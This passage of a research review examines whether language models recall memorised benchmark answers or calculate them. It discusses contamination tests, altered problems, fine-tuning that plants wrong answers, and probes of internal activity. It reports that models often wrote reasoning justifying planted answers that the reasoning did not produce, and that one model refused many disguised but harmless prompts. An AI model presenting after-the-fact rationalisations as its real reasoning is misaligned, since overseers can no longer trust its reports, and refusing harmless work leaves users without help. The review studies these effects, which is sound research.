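The researchers' explanation of the mechanism suggests another difference. The training method stops rewarding a change once a token's probability has moved by more than 20% of its earlier value. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, so random rewards tend to push it up. A token at 0.5 stays roughly between 0.4 and 0.6. Random rewards therefore reinforce whatever the model is already confident about. The model could be confident because it remembers the problems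 or because it finds them easy. New competition problems on which the model was equally confident would have been a better control. Part of the gain on MATH-500 also came from formatting, because the trained model mostly returned to the score the original model got without the standard chat formatting.

### Altered problems, with and without written steps

Lan and colleagues came closer to testing for remembered answers. They made two models answer immediately by starting each reply for them with the words that introduce a final answer. They compared the original problems with reworded versions and with versions that had new numbers but the same logic. The developers of both models had confirmed training on the GSM8K and MATH problems used in the study. GSM1K, a benchmark similar to GSM8K, appeared after both models' training cutoffs.

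| Model and benchmark | Original | Reworded | New numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, MATH (seen) | 49.3% | 43.1% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek-Math, MATH (seen) | 37.3% | 30.0% | 20.4% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM8K (seen) | 29.7% | 27.3% | 21.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, GSM1K (unseen) | 23.3% | not tested | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math, GSM1K (unseen) | 16.0% | not tested | 18.3% |

The models did much better on problems they had seen, as long as the numbers stayed the same. About two thirds of Qwen's 18-point advantage on MATH remained after rewording, so what it had learned depended largely on a question's content, not only its wording.

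To express the strength of this evidence, Lan and colleagues convert the p-value of each comparison into a "contamination confidence":

$$C=\frac{B}{B+1},\qquad B=\frac{1}{-e\,p\ln p}\quad\text{for } p\le 1/e$$

For example, a p-value of 0.01 gives a confidence of 0.89. This is an upper limit on the probability of contamination for someone who started with even odds. It does not estimate how many answers the model recalled.

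Without writing any steps, Qwen also solved 31% of the MATH problems that had new numbers. It can't have remembered those answers, so it must have calculated or guessed them. A correct answer without written steps therefore doesn't show recall. To separate memory from hidden calculation, *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) also uses edits that change a question's meaning.

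When the models could write out their reasoning, the difference between original and altered problems was no longer statistically significant. Lan and colleagues take this to mean that reasoning masks memorisation. But it also shows that the models could solve the altered problems, where a remembered answer would be wrong, so their written steps probably helped them reach those answers. On the original problems, calculation and memory give the same answer, so we can't tell from accuracy which one the model used.

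One of their measures, how often Qwen's immediate answer matched its answer after reasoning, bears on faithfulness. The answers matched on 46% of the original MATH problems and 30% of those with new numbers. On GSM1K, the figures were 23% and 22%. The written reasoning was therefore unnecessary more often when the model had seen the problem, though a model may still use steps it doesn't need.

Exposure can also teach a model how to solve problems. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that training models on leaked solutions with full reasoning raised their confidence about as much on similar, unseen problems as on the leaked ones. Comparing seen with unseen problems would miss this effect.

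Some newer models lose little accuracy on altered problems. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) disguised problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions in 13 ways, for example by reversing the words or writing the text in a zigzag. Average accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for the small Nemotron-7B. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52%, mostly because it refused many of the prompts.

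These results are good evidence that the two strongest models can cope with unusual text, but they don't rule out recall. The prompts explained each disguise and told the model to decode the problem first. After that, the model had the original problem again and could have remembered its answer. Different alterations to the problem about books show why this matters:

| Change | Calculated answer | Remembered answer |
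|---|---|---|
| Disguised or reworded, same numbers | 160 pages | 160 |
| New numbers: 15 inches, 90 pages per inch, 5 books | 270 pages | 160 |
| Reversed: 6 books average 160 pages, so how thick is the stack? | 12 inches | 160 |
| A contradictory condition added | No solution | 160 |

*ReverseMath* (2026) generates problems of the reversed kind automatically by hiding a number in the question and supplying the original answer. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026) includes contradictory conditions as one of seven kinds of change. It calls a model's success on a problem "spurious" if any of the seven lowers accuracy by at least 25 points. But the six kinds other than contradictory conditions leave the answer unchanged and include typing errors and distracting text, so a spurious success in this sense may reflect fragility rather than recall.

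New numbers can also make a problem harder. Lan and colleagues kept the numbers similar in size, and human raters judged 94 of 100 altered MATH problems to be as difficult as the originals. Other studies have made more drastic changes, so a fall in accuracy in those studies may just reflect harder arithmetic.

### Planted answers against misleading reasoning

An experimenter can create a memory in a model instead of looking for natural ones. In *Reasoning or Retrieval?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) chose multiple-choice questions that a model could answer correctly, then fine-tuned it to associate each question with a particular wrong answer. In a separate condition, they added a misleading sentence to the model's own reasoning, such as a claim that a reliable expert favoured option B. They also combined the two, using different wrong answers for the planted memory and the misleading sentence.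 They tested 11 open models with about 1 to 32 billion parameters.

Both interventions changed answers in every setting. In the combined test on mathematics and logic questions, R1-Llama-8B, which had learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1, gave the planted answer 38% of the time and the answer suggested in its reasoning another 38%. After reinforcement learning on such questions, both figures fell to 26%, and accuracy on ordinary questions rose from 72.5% to 86.9%. Adding a step that made the model forget memorised answers lowered the figures to 23% and 20% and raised accuracy to 89.1%.

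Models often wrote reasoning that supported the planted answer. Smaller models and those that had learned by imitation did this more often. This is the most direct evidence here that a model can justify a stored answer with reasoning that did not produce it, because the experimenters planted the answer.

They also identified a likely mechanism in R1-Llama-8B's attention heads, the components that pass information between tokens. They selected the 5% of heads whose activity best predicted which answer the model would give. Replacing these heads' activity with activity recorded from the original model restored the original answer 87.2% of the time, compared with 5.3% for random heads. The reverse replacement produced the planted answer 89.5% of the time, compared with 2.1% for random heads.

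The method assumes that planted memories work like natural ones. But as in the fine-tuning experiments on tables, the training was far more concentrated than natural exposure, which also often includes a correct solution. Natural recall may also look different. In *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), a model solved two contaminated coding problems with identical code in five separate sessions and showed no reasoning, though the study covered only nine problems.

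Results from the misleading sentence are harder to interpret. If a model follows the sentence, this shows that text in the reasoning can change the answer, but not that the model normally reaches its answers by reasoning. If it doesn't follow the sentence, it may be relying on its earlier steps, or it may have settled on the answer before writing them. Both interventions had the least effect on mathematics and logic questions, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the models are really calculating and are more confident in their calculations.

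### Tracing tokens to the training data

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, tried to attribute each token of a model's reasoning to patterns in its training data. They used OLMo 2, with 13 billion parameters, because its training data are public and searchable. For each token, they took the 20 continuations that the model considered most likely and compared their probabilities with how often they occurred in the training data. They calculated three scores, each a rank correlation:

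- The local score counts how often each continuation follows the words immediately before it.
- The mid-range score counts how often it appears together with influential words from earlier in the model's answer.
- The long-range score does the same with influential words from the prompt.

The score is 1 if the model prefers exactly the continuations that are most frequent in the training data. In one example, the model miscounted the fruit in a list and wrote that an item was "appearing 5 times". The 5 had a local score of 0.81, because "appearing 5" is a common phrase, but a long-range score of only 0.03.

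On GSM8K, the local score was the highest of the three for 67% of the wrong tokens. The method always picks one of the three as the main source, even if all the scores are low, so this doesn't mean that memorisation caused 67% of the errors. The scores did help locate errors. In faulty steps on GSM8K and its altered versions, the token with the highest score was one of the wrong ones 45.5% of the time, compared with 15.8% for a random choice. Both figures depend on an automatic grader to find the faulty step and on GPT-4o to mark the wrong tokens in it.

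The method also treats agreement with training-data frequencies as a sign of memorisation. But after "2 + 2 =", the most frequent continuation is also the correct one, so a model that calculates would get a high score too. On ordinary problems, correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones. The pattern reversed on altered problems, where Li and colleagues think the model relied on familiar phrases that did not fit. The alterations lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 82.0% to 25.6%, but they included decimals and binary numbers, which would make the arithmetic harder for anyone.

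### Measures of recall inside the network

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested when a model's final answer becomes detectable. They trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the answer from the model's internal activity, and had another LLM predict it from the reasoning written so far. On MMLU, a broad set of mostly factual questions, the probe was accurate almost from the start, long before the written reasoning revealed the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the probe and the other LLM became more accurate together.

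Their measure compares how quickly the two kinds of prediction improve during the reasoning. It is near 0 when the written steps and the internal answer develop together. It was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond for DeepSeek-R1, and 0.435 and 0.227 for GPT-OSS-120B. The probe was trained on MMLU, which might have given it an advantage on that benchmark, but interrupting the model and asking for its answer gave the same pattern.

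An answer that is detectable early could come from general knowledge, memory of that exact question or a quick calculation. Both benchmarks are public, so this comparison is between easy and hard questions rather than seen and unseen ones.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for recall in Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training with rewards unrelated to correctness. They treated a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before this training and right afterwards. Restoring parts of layers 18 to 20 to their earlier state lowered accuracy on the leaked MATH-500 questions from 98% to 86%, but barely changed accuracy on questions outside the leaked group.

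They also built a detector for recall. It flagged 79 of 128 leaked MATH-500 questions, but none of 30 AIME 2025 questions and none of 100 LiveMathBench questions. When they suppressed the suspected memory components for flagged questions only, 19 answers became wrong. The other 60 flagged answers stayed correct, so the model either did not rely on those components or could also reach the answers another way.

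The main weakness is the definition of a leaked question, because a model can also improve by learning the expected format. In one test, the original model correctly answered 78% of the leaked MATH-500 questions, even though these were supposed to be questions it had got wrong, so the label may depend on the test settings. Yan and colleagues also treat MinervaMath as contaminated, but Wu and colleagues found that the same model could complete almost none of its problems. Yan and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a smaller Qwen2.5 model but not in Llama, and limit their claim to the Qwen2.5 family.

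Recall and reasoning may not be fully separable inside a model. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) argues that one direction in a model's internal activity controls the balance between them. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that such a direction can distinguish reasoning questions from factual ones, but questions whether it stays the same after further training. It is also easier to distinguish two kinds of question than to show how a model answered a particular one. *Reason to Rote* (2025) found that memorisation relies partly on the same mechanisms as reasoning. Disabling important attention heads usually harmed reasoning more than recall, which suggests that memories are spread across the network.

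### Which results carry over to tables

Researchers can apply the same basic test to feature attributions, because changing the number of pages per inch in a problem is much like changing a person's age in Adult. They can also ask the model for a prediction with and without reasons. If the prediction is the same, the reasons were not necessary for it. Much of Qwen's advantage on MATH remained after rewording, so GPT-4's stable accuracy on the reworded Adult table may also have come partly from familiarity with the dataset.

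Altered problems are more informative in mathematics because their correct answers can be calculated. If the stack of books gets thicker, arithmetic gives the new average. But if an experimenter changes a person in the Adult dataset from married to single, nobody can look up the altered person's true income, so we can see whether the prediction changes but can't check whether the new one is correct.

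Readers also can't check a feature ranking step by step. A correct calculation leads to its answer, so a reader can at least confirm that the written steps could have produced it. A ranking such as education, marital status and capital gain doesn't lead to any particular prediction, and it has no intermediate results where a slip like the triangle's 16 and 13 could appear. Testing its faithfulness requires measured attributions or an examination of the network's internals.

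The encouraging results for mathematics also may not apply to tables. Planted answers had the least effect in mathematics and logic, and written reasoning tracked the internal answer best on difficult questions with several steps. Predicting an income from a row of the Adult dataset probably takes fewer steps, so a model may be more likely to decide first and give its reasons afterwards. However, neither Wang and colleagues nor Boppana and colleagues tested tables.
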